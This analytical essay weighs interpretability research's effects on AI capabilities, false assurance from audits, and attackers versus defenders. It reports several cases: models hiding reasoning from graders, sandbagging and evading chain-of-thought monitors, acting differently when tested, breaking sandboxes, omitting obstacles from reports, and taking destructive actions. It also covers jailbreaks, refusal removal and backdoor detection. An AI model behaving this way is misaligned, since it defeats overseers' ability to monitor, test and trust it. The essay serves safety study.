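The H3 experiments further reduce the credit interpretability deserves for hybrids. H3 on its own beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points of perplexity, but when both designs kept two attention layers, the gap shrank to 0.2 points (19.6 against 19.8). Most of the advantage of a layer designed for recall disappeared once attention could handle recall. Later hybrids also seem to rely on attention for recall, since the three that Michalak and Abreu tested lost all ability to find a hidden fact with attention switched off.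 Companies that sell hybrids may therefore gain more from the lower computing requirements of recurrent layers than from the recall ability that interpretability helped to add. This is only suggestive, because Mamba's selection mechanism may help with much else besides recall.

One can turn these doubts into a rough estimate. Suppose a new design saves a fraction c of the computation needed for a given level of performance, and that developers' effective computing power grows by a factor g each year. The design then brings AI forward by

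months gained = 12 × ln(1 / (1 − c)) / ln(g)

If we assume, for illustration, fourfold annual growth, Hyena's 20% saving gives a lead of 1.9 months. If there is a one-in-five chance that the design depended on interpretability, the expected contribution of interpretability is about 12 days. It could be smaller, because a saving measured in small models may not hold in large ones, and the lead lasts only until someone would have found the same design anyway. It could be larger if the design leads to further ones.

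A new architecture can also set back interpretability. Existing tools carried over fairly well to Mamba, but some safety researchers fear a cycle in which people understand a network slightly better, designers use that insight to build a more complicated one, and the understanding is out of date again.

### Faster inference and better debugging

The clearest savings from looking inside transformers came from people trying to make them more efficient. In 2023, researchers noticed that many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens are meaningless. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so when no token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and the first few tokens act as an "attention sink". This explained why models broke down when developers saved memory by discarding the oldest tokens of a long conversation.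 The problem went away when the first few tokens were kept.

This discovery counts as interpretability under a broad definition, and the explanation led directly to the fix. But the people who did the work were trying to improve efficiency, and they would presumably have done it even if no safety researcher had ever studied a transformer. The case is therefore better evidence that understanding networks is valuable than that safety research causes harm.

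Gated attention, which Alibaba's Qwen team described in 2025, is a weaker example of interpretability research leading to a capabilities gain. A gate after each attention head can scale its output towards zero, so a head with nothing to contribute no longer needs a sink. The change improved performance and made training more stable, and Alibaba adopted it in its models. The team compared more than 30 variants to find out where gates worked best, so much of the gain came from trial and error, although the absence of sinks is a good explanation of why the gates help.

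Compression has a similar history. A method called Deja Vu speeds up a model without retraining it by predicting which neurons and attention heads matter for a given input and skipping the rest. Researchers have to examine activations to learn that so many neurons and heads can be skipped, but they don't have to know what any neuron means, so this kind of work gets little from the more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks.

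Debugging is closer to what safety researchers do. Some people think it absurd that developers build such complex systems without detailed tools for inspecting them, and expect good tools to speed up progress a great deal. Interpretability did lead developers to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in Russian. But searching the training data for mismatched languages might have revealed the same fault, and the fix made the model more reliable but not more intelligent.

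### Using interpretability to shape training

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them during training as well as afterwards, which it calls "intentional design". In ordinary training, developers reward a model's outputs and find out later what it has learned. If they could see what a set of examples was teaching, they might remove those that teach a bad habit. They might also use a probe as part of the reward. For instance, a probe that detects when a model is unsure of a fact could be used to discourage it from making facts up.

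If this works, the research will have improved models on purpose. The same technique could make a model more honest and more useful to paying customers, so it is hard to say how much of the result is safety and how much is capability. Whether developers credit interpretability research as an inspiration hardly matters here, because they would use the tool itself. Its counterfactual effect depends on whether it works better than the ordinary methods of curating data and rewarding answers, which developers already use heavily.

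Critics worry most that using interpretability tools in training will make the tools less reliable. If training rewards a model for satisfying a probe, the model may learn to represent the same thing in a way the probe misses. Developers would then have a more capable model and a less trustworthy probe. This is why Amodei warned against training models to pass his scan. Using a probe to filter examples before training puts less pressure on it than rewarding the model for the probe's readings, and developers could also keep some probes out of training altogether. Neither precaution prevents spillover into capabilities, though, and commercial developers would have a strong reason to use any method that works well.

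Interpretability could also bring more money into AI without improving any model. In "The Urgency of Interpretability," Amodei argues that companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they can't set limits on its mistakes. In mortgage assessment, laws that require an explanation can rule it out entirely. Better explanations would open these markets, and developers could spend the revenue on larger models. This isn't capability spillover in the strict sense, but it could also shorten timelines. The effect is hard to estimate and may be small, since developers have many other customers.

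### What a harmless record would prove

Some people find the history almost entirely reassuring. One participant in the 2023 debate asked for a single example of a substantial advance in the state of the art in which understanding a network's internals had been decisive, and claimed that interpretability research had caused practically no spillover. That was close to true at the time. Mamba makes it less true, but it is still hard to show from the evidence on Mamba that such understanding was decisive.

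The same participant thought that people should measure spillover instead of arguing about it. Researchers can record how much a technique improves a safety goal, such as finding a hidden backdoor in a model, and whether it also raises general performance. This is a good test for techniques applied directly to a model. But it would have missed H3 completely, because the induction-heads paper didn't improve any model itself and only had an effect through other people's ideas.

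Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, noted that many techniques for making a network more interpretable also make it worse at its task. Examples are bottlenecks, which force information through a narrow channel, and methods that separate a network into distinct modules. A company that wants the strongest possible model has little reason to adopt them. One exception is the softmax linear unit, an activation function Anthropic proposed in 2022, which made more neurons understandable with almost no loss in performance. Casper's point is a reason to expect less direct spillover from interpretable designs, but it doesn't apply when designers use an insight from interpretability research to build a network that is faster but no easier to interpret.

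Hobbhahn and Chan gave two reasons not to be very reassured by the record. The first was that a few papers probably account for most of the effect. Most papers change little, while one like the paper that introduced the transformer changes the whole field. If one interpretability paper in 200 led to a large gain in capability, there would still be a 61% chance that the next 100 led to none, so 100 harmless papers would not rule out a serious risk from the next. The benefits may be just as concentrated, so it is equally hard to conclude from a disappointing record that the field will never help safety.

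Their other reason was that spillover into capabilities may grow in proportion to how useful the tools are. Interpretability tools have so far done little for either capabilities or safety, perhaps because they aren't yet good enough. A theory of superposition that let researchers read every feature in a model might also show designers how to get the same performance with far less computation. Mckernon and Shovelain are especially worried about tools that help an AI system understand itself. They point out that GPT-4 had already written explanations of neurons in the older GPT-2, and they fear that a system able to explain its own neurons could use this ability to improve itself. The effects of such self-improvement depend heavily on how fast takeoff is.

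The proportionality claim means that the field's record is a poor guide to the size of its future effects, but it doesn't by itself mean that the research is harmful. If a discovery twice as useful for safety is also twice as useful for capabilities, the benefit and the harm both double, and whichever was larger stays larger. If discoveries became much more useful, a field that has done slightly more good than harm would then do much more good than harm.

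Interpretability's net effect can change sign between timelines only if its capability and safety effects arrive at different times. Nate Soares, a safety researcher whom Mckernon and Shovelain quote, expects a field successful enough to matter to come across serious capability improvements "before it saves us". Suppose each of ten steps towards full understanding does 1 unit of harm by speeding up AI, and the tenth also brings 15 units of safety. The research has done 9 units of net harm after nine steps and 5 units of net good after ten. If powerful AI arrives after six steps, the research has done 6 units of harm and brought no safety benefit.

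How well this argument applies depends on whether partial understanding of a model is useful. Ruling out deception may require full understanding, but probes already catch misuse and audits sometimes find a hidden objective without it. These benefits are modest, and so far the spillover into capabilities looks modest too. One influential paper perhaps sped up progress by a few weeks, an estimate based on generous assumptions about how much Mamba and related architectures depended on it.

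## Whether interpretability makes unsafe models look safe

Interpretability research could also do harm without improving any model, if people release an unsafe model because an audit of its internals found nothing. For this to happen, the audit has to miss a real danger, the people deciding on the release have to believe the result and release a model they would otherwise have held back, and the model has to do serious harm. If any of these conditions isn't met, the audit has caused no damage. For example, if a developer would have released the model anyway, an audit that missed the danger didn't make the outcome worse.

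The first link is easy to support, since tools that read activations failed in more than half of the runs on even the easiest AuditBench models. There is less evidence for the other links, and most of it is indirect.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose developers audit 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. The audit catches 60% of the unsafe models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It therefore passes 40 unsafe models and 855 safe ones. Of the 895 models that pass, 4.5% are unsafe.

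A developer that thinks the audit catches 95% of unsafe models expects only 5 of them to pass, and puts the risk at 5/860, or 0.6%. The real risk is 40/895, or 4.5%, almost eight times as high. Whether the mistake matters depends on how much risk the developer accepts. If it accepts at most 2%, it would hold every model without an audit, and would also hold the models that passed if it knew how weak the audit was. Because it overrates the audit, it releases all 895 that passed, including the 40 unsafe ones. If it accepts up to 15%, it would have released all 1,000 models without an audit, so the audit keeps 60 unsafe ones off the market.

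A developer with a limit of 5% can know exactly how good the audit is and still release 40 unsafe models that it would have held without one. This isn't false assurance, because the developer's belief is correct, but the harm is the same. The developer's behavior resembles risk compensation, in which people with safer equipment take more risks. Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) argued that American drivers had offset new safety features by driving more dangerously, and that the rules therefore saved no lives overall. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) found that seat belt laws did save lives, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving. Risk compensation is therefore possible but far from automatic, and drivers are a poor guide to how companies behave.

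The earlier formula for the risk after a clean audit left out false alarms. They are easy to include if one writes the risk as odds:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

As before, d is the share of unsafe models that the audit catches, and f is the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 0.4/0.95 gives odds of about 0.047, which is the same 4.5% risk. The fraction is the pass rate of unsafe models divided by that of safe models. If the two rates are equal, the fraction is 1, and even a convincing clean result is no evidence that the model is safe.

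### When an audit lowers harm

Let r be the chance that a developer would release an unsafe model without the audit, and m the audit's miss rate, the share of unsafe models that it passes. If the developer now releases every model with a clean audit and holds every other model, the chance of releasing an unsafe model changes from r to m. The audit lowers harm only if

r > m

If an audit misses 40% of unsafe models and developers release every model that passes, a developer who would have released 90 out of 100 unsafe models now releases 40. One who would have released only 20 also releases 40, so the audit doubles the harm. A weak audit therefore adds the most harm when the developer is cautious. The AI auditor failed at least 85% of the time to find the hidden objective that Anthropic had trained into a model. An audit that weak would reduce harm only if the developer would otherwise have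 released more than 85% of unsafe models.

This condition assumes, among other things, that the developer doesn't release flagged models. If the developer releases a share s of them anyway, an unsafe model's chance of release becomes m + (1 − m)s. With s at 20%, that is 52% instead of 40%. Repeated audits can raise the chance further. Suppose a developer responds to each warning with superficial retraining that leaves the danger in place, then audits the model again. If each audit has an independent 40% chance of missing the danger, an unsafe model has a 78% chance of passing within three attempts.

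The condition also assumes that nothing is lost by holding a model, although the audit wrongly flags 45 safe models, some of which might have been useful for safety work. It also assumes that held models are harmless, but *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Counting that harm doesn't change the break-even point, but it reduces the audit's effect. If an unsafe model used only inside the company does 30% as much expected harm as a released one, every difference the audit makes shrinks by 30%.

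The most important assumption is that a clean audit is enough for release. If a developer instead adds the audit to all its existing requirements, an unsafe model has to get past both, so even a poor audit helps if it catches anything the other requirements miss. A clean result creates false assurance only if it replaces some other reason for caution. That can happen unintentionally, for instance if a rushed team runs fewer behavioural tests because the internal scan looked good.

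### Sensible explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 places and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, about 500 would seem to respond by chance.

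Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They randomized its weights, so it had learned nothing, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. This is presumably partly because a random network still passes along information about the words it receives, so the probe itself can learn that "awful" indicates a negative sentence.

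Some other interpretability methods have the same problem as probes. Méloux and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in randomly initialized transformers. In other work, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, still looked plausible after researchers had scrambled the model's weights. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have also found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

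Méloux and colleagues trace these failures to non-identifiability, which means that more than one explanation fits the available data. Causal experiments don't always fix this, because networks often have redundant pathways, and when one is disabled another can produce the same behavior. Researchers have disabled components that seemed causally important without changing what the network did. An auditor who disables a suspicious component and sees no change could wrongly dismiss it as harmless.

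A simple precaution is to run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and count only the effects that exceed those found in the copy. When Méloux and colleagues did this for probes, some of the discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller. They call this test a very low bar, and some of the work on large models would pass it easily. For example, the swap from Texas to California changed Claude's answer to the right capital, which wouldn't happen in a network with random weights because it hasn't learned any capitals.

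Some explanation methods can also highlight different parts of an input after a minor change, even when the model's prediction stays the same. Sparse autoencoders are sensitive to deliberately chosen changes too. Researchers found these changes by searching for inputs that break the tool, so the results don't show how often an ordinary rewording would hide a dangerous feature. But they do mean that when a tool detects no dangerous feature on one prompt, the result may not hold for a nearly identical one.

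The random-network results mostly involve seeing something that isn't there. They still bear on unsafe releases, which require missing a real problem, because an auditor who has found a satisfying and harmless account of what a model is doing may stop looking. If a tool gives a sensible account of nearly any network, unsafe models will get one about as often as safe ones, and the fraction in the odds formula will be close to 1. But no auditors made decisions in these experiments, so the results can't show how often people are misled.

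### Who trusts explanations too much

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) asked people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a statistical model. Participants who could see how the model calculated its prediction were worse than those who couldn't at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual flat. The researchers suspected that they had too much information to take in. This is good causal evidence because participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, but they weren't experts and had little at stake.

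Studies of professionals are more relevant here. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research which found that even experienced machine-learning developers misuse interpretability tools and trust them too much. The paper also reports interviews with ten developers and researchers who used such tools, mostly SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the input variables. All ten relied on a ranking of variables by average importance, although they knew some of its flaws. Such a ranking can hide a variable that rarely matters but is decisive when it does.

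Okeson and colleagues then showed seven of the ten the usual ranking for a model that predicted either income or risk of death, and afterwards added rankings based on other summaries, such as the range of a variable's effects. The participants became less sure that they understood the model. This suggests that developers can reduce overconfidence by showing auditors several views that disagree. But the participants worried about how long the rankings would take to compare, and time is often short before a release.

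Seven interviews without a comparison group can't show how common over-trust is or how much it would affect a decision. SHAP also explains a prediction in terms of its inputs and doesn't need to examine a network's internal computation. People might distrust a bar chart about income but be impressed by a feature labelled "deception", or the reverse.

A more relevant experiment would give release committees identical files on a model, except that some would include a clean interpretability result. Each member would estimate the risk and say whether to release the model. If the clean result lowered estimates by more than the tool's miss rate justified, that would be direct evidence for the second link. None of the studies here did anything like this, and the committees at the leading companies are small, so the experiment would be hard to run on the people who make these decisions.

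### What system cards say about interpretability

The leading developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the tests they ran. Anthropic's cards include the most interpretability work. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and circuit graphs as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

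Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, is the most explicit use of interpretability as reassurance. It rates the risk that the model would act against its developers in a way that contributes to serious harm as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Part of the argument is that those earlier models probably had no dangerous goal. Anthropic believes they couldn't have hidden one reliably across heavy use, so somebody would have noticed warning signs, and nobody did. Since Anthropic developed Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way, the new model probably doesn't have such a goal either.

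Anthropic points out a gap in this argument. A model might decide that it can't risk getting caught and behave well for many months, so the absence of warning signs is weak evidence. The company considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, and says it is "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of interpretability work it has done on recent models. Interpretability therefore supports the argument where observing behaviour helps least. But that work was on the earlier models, and Anthropic gives the comparison with them less weight than before because Mythos Preview is so much more capable.

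This passage comes closest of anything in these documents to counting a clean internal result in a model's favour, but its claims are modest. Anthropic describes its interpretability work as limited and bases its rating on much other evidence, including how the model behaved in pilot use and how well the company's monitoring would catch misbehaviour. A developer who believed that its audit caught 95% of dangers would presumably write more confidently.

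The reassurance didn't lead to a general release, either. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. It did use the model widely inside the company. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial wiki, staff, including interpretability researchers, had 24 hours to run about a dozen quick checks before Anthropic let the model work in its internal coding tools. If so, a clean interpretability result may have helped get the model approved for those tools, though it would have been one of several checks.

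In later cards, the risk rating changed for other reasons. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and rated its alignment risk as very low. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) raises the rating to low and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The rating was still low for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability as part of Anthropic's evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and testing by outside groups.

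It is hard to tell how much any one of these affects the rating, because Anthropic doesn't publish a formula for turning evidence into a rating. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards in detail, is sceptical of the small steps between ratings. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he treats them as based on impressions, although he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

OpenAI seems to rely more on behavioural evidence. The alignment chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or fakes good behaviour in tests. A separate chapter covers how well people can monitor it. No heading in either chapter mentions interpretability, though some of the tests may use it.

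### Decisions to release and to hold

The public record gives little support to the claim that interpretability has already caused an unsafe release. There is no public case of a developer releasing a model because of an interpretability result. But companies rarely publish the discussions behind a release decision, and a result that found no problems could influence those discussions without appearing in a system card.

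Whether a clean interpretability audit could cause the release of an unsafe model depends on r, the chance that the developer would have released the model anyway. If developers never held models back, a clean audit couldn't change their decisions, but they sometimes do. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Both are faults in behaviour, and OpenAI didn't mention any finding about the model's internals.

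Less than two months later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's summary of the tests, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous release, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime, so the delay may well have lowered the risk. But the delay was short, and nothing in the summary suggests that OpenAI was waiting to understand the model better.

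In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Two months later, it still kept Mythos Preview from general release, but outsiders have less reason to count on a company to hold a model back when it hasn't pledged to.

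Some staff at both companies doubt that executives will hold back when it matters. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described unreleased models that many employees no longer think can be released safely. Some want to keep such models inside the companies, others want to stop training new ones, and some fear that executives will put profits first. These sources are anonymous and may not be typical. Both companies say they have accepted delays for safety, but Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that neither has announced a general halt to releases.

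This suggests that r is high but below 1, and that it varies from model to model. A high r is bad for the world, but it makes an audit less likely to backfire. If a developer would release 95% of unsafe models anyway, an audit that misses 40% of them looks like a large improvement, provided the developer acts on its warnings. But a company that releases 95% of unsafe models may not act on them. If it releases half of the models that the audit flags, 70% of unsafe models are released, which is still better than 95%. If it releases 95% of flagged models, the total rises to 97%, because the audit's only effect is that models with clean results are now always released.

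False assurance is therefore most dangerous at companies that would otherwise be careful. Their staff may be the least likely to overrate an audit, but they may also be under pressure to find a responsible way to approve a model. That pressure depends on how close competitors are, which depends on timelines and takeoff speed.

The risk of false reassurance could also grow as the tools improve. Amodei expects scans of a model's internals to become a key part of how developers test and deploy the most capable systems. He says Anthropic's goal is interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. An audit that catches 60% of unsafe models arguably meets that description, yet a clean result would still leave a 4.5% risk that the model is unsafe. Amodei doesn't want governments to require such scans yet, because it isn't clear what a law should require. Waiting is also sensible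 because a legal requirement could make a clean scan look like official permission to release the model.

### When the inside of a model raises the alarm

However, many of the interpretability findings in recent system cards are alarming. During tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's tools detected features related to concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was breaking rules. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes an episode from training in which the model reasoned internally about how to hide what it had done from the program grading it, but left this out of its written reasoning. Someone who read only its written reasoning would have trusted the model too much. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic considers the final version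 greatly improved.

Similarly, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals appeared to represent these actions as transgressive. This makes innocent explanations, such as misunderstood instructions, less plausible.

The most useful warnings are about the tests themselves. An investigator with interpretability tools examines transcripts of Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's suspicion that it was being tested seems to have influenced something it chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

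A rough calculation shows why this should reduce trust in behavioural tests. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 5% of situations but always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 tests would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If it suspects a test in 43 of them, only the other 57 can reveal misbehaviour, and the chance rises to 5.4%. The unsafe model is then about nine times as likely to pass every test as it would seem. In this case, interpretability would correct false assurance that came from the behavioural tests.

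But a score of 6 doesn't show whether the model's suspicion made it behave better or worse. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating the size or even the direction of the effect, without which readers can't tell how far to discount the other results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), an outside researcher, began to measure this kind of effect with an ordinary behavioural experiment. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%).

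The result is tentative, since peralice did the work in a couple of days and used one unusually obvious cue, but it suggests that some of the improvement in recent models may come from recognising tests. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, for example, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security reports that the newer model also said it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

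Peralice's experiment needed no access to the model's internals, so interpretability isn't the only way to find out that a model behaves differently in tests. But interpretability can also detect suspicion that the model never expresses. Anthropic's published scores did roughly the opposite of making a model look safe, because they gave outsiders a reason to question the company's own tests.

A warning from interpretability prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5 knew it was breaking rules and still released it, with an alignment risk that Anthropic first described as low in the card's summary and later corrected to very low. The decision may have been right, since a model can know that an action is forbidden without having any larger plan. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior, and Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because of its capabilities.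 Interpretability has yet to be the stated reason for stopping or allowing a release. Its effect on these decisions has probably been small in both directions, and it will grow only if developers rely on the tools more.

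## Whether interpretability helps attackers more than defenders

People who want to misuse AI can read published interpretability research, but most of them use a model through a company's website or programming interface, where they see only its outputs. Interpretability tools usually need a model's weights or activations, so these attackers can't run most of them.

The research might help three other kinds of attacker more. Some people remove safeguards from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Thieves may steal the private weights of a closed model. An AI system may learn from published papers how people inspect it, and use that knowledge to hide what it is doing. In each case, the research should be blamed only for what it adds to the methods the attacker already has.

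### Open models and stolen weights

Research that located refusal behaviour inside models made it easier to remove from open-weight models. But attackers could already remove it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted only tampered models that had lost at most 10% of their score on a general knowledge test. Every model, including five that researchers had specially hardened, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most severe attack was usually a form of fine-tuning.

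A determined attacker would therefore have succeeded without interpretability research, which mainly helps people with less money or patience. Even that help matters less because one person can share a modified model with everyone. Suppose 1,000 people want an unrestricted model and ten of them can make one by fine-tuning. If one of the ten uploads the result, all 1,000 can get it. An easier method might let 200 people make one, but it doesn't increase the number who can get one. It could still matter in the first days after a release, before anyone has shared a modified version.

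Someone who steals closed weights can do everything the user of an open model can, and the developer no longer sees the queries. A group that can steal from a leading AI company can presumably also fine-tune a model, so interpretability adds little to its abilities here either. Ordinary security is the main protection. For example, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of its models and has tightened access to its systems.

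### AI systems that know about the tools

Language models learn from internet text, including interpretability papers. In a comment on Marius Hobbhahn's post *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Peter Park compared publishing a tool to giving the enemy a battle plan, since a misaligned AI trained on the whole internet would know how the tool works and what researchers expect to see. Models do absorb safety research. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes brought up invented details from published experiments on misaligned AI, such as a fictional chicken company.

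Knowing how a probe works doesn't necessarily enable a model to fool it, because the model may not be able to control the activations the probe reads. The closest evidence is about written reasoning. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when researchers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past monitors during simulated sabotage. OpenAI concluded that such models could evade monitors of their chain of thought under adversarial conditions. But a model probably has more control over what it writes than over its activations, so these results don't show that it could hide from a probe.

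In ordinary use, Anthropic detected attempts by Claude Opus 5 to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to use a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. All of these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task. The figure excludes any attempts that the monitoring missed.

*Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel* describes a more extreme danger, in which an AI arranges its internals so that reading them is dangerous to people. A commenter replied that this seems to assume a superintelligence rather than a capable successor to current models. If so, how soon the danger arises depends on the speed of takeoff.

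Developers could also keep this knowledge from a model. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes leaving the research out of training. To people who want AI's help with alignment, it replies that developers could first check that a model without this knowledge is safe, then fine-tune it on alignment research under close monitoring. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests that filtering might reduce performance only slightly. Its keyword filter removed most text about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the resulting models did about as well on capability tests. Interpretability papers would be a much smaller share. But a model that can search the web could still look them up.

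### Probes as misuse detectors

Defenders' clearest practical gain has come from probes. Google DeepMind uses them in Gemini, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced probes with Claude Opus 4.6 to flag possible misuse in real time. OpenAI added similar detectors, which it calls activation classifiers, with GPT-5.6.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified each request as harmful or not from its text. These requests are difficult to classify because a criminal and a security engineer may ask almost the same question.

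| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks reworded by an AI to avoid detection missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

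The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A simple probe that averages over the whole text missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful lines. The selected probe instead scores short stretches of text and uses the highest score.

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.7%, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If 100 in a million requests are attacks, the probe catches about 91 of them and flags about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 78 is real. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe alone for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Gemini. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

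Anthropic has a similar system for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to a separate AI classifier, and the system decided those cases using a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores. The system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal and used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a classifier on every exchange.

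Testers then spent about 1,736 hours trying to break it. In 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. An earlier two-stage system without probes had five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. This difference could easily be chance, because testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one weakness if the new system were no safer. The cost saving is much better established than any safety gain over the earlier system.

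There is better evidence that probes catch attacks other methods miss. On jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers did.

However, looking inside a model doesn't always help. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that internal monitors were nearly perfect on requests like those in their training data but much worse on reworded ones. At the same false alarm rate, one published monitor caught 23% of the harmful requests, while the models refused 32%. With 2,000 training examples of each kind, a linear probe did about as well as a simple classifier that read only the text.

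Activations may be more valuable when the concern is that the model itself is misbehaving. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes detected sabotage better than every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, and they didn't need its chain of thought. But a probe can only be as accurate as the model's own beliefs, so it may miss damage that the model doesn't know it is doing. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that ten or fewer examples of misbehaviour can help train a probe if examples of good behaviour are plentiful. This reduces the need for labelled examples of deception, though somebody still has to catch the first few cases.

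Probes also need maintenance. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a harmless update to a model can change how often a probe built for the earlier version raises false alarms, even if the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Developers can catch most of these failures by running the probe on a trusted set of harmless prompts after each update.

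### Finding tampering and surviving it

A modified model that someone downloads may contain a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes it misbehave. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a detector built from the differences between a modified model's weights and the original's. In the median case, it caught every use of a backdoor, with few false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that often identifies part of the hidden phrase, out of tens of thousands of possible tokens, without running the suspect model.

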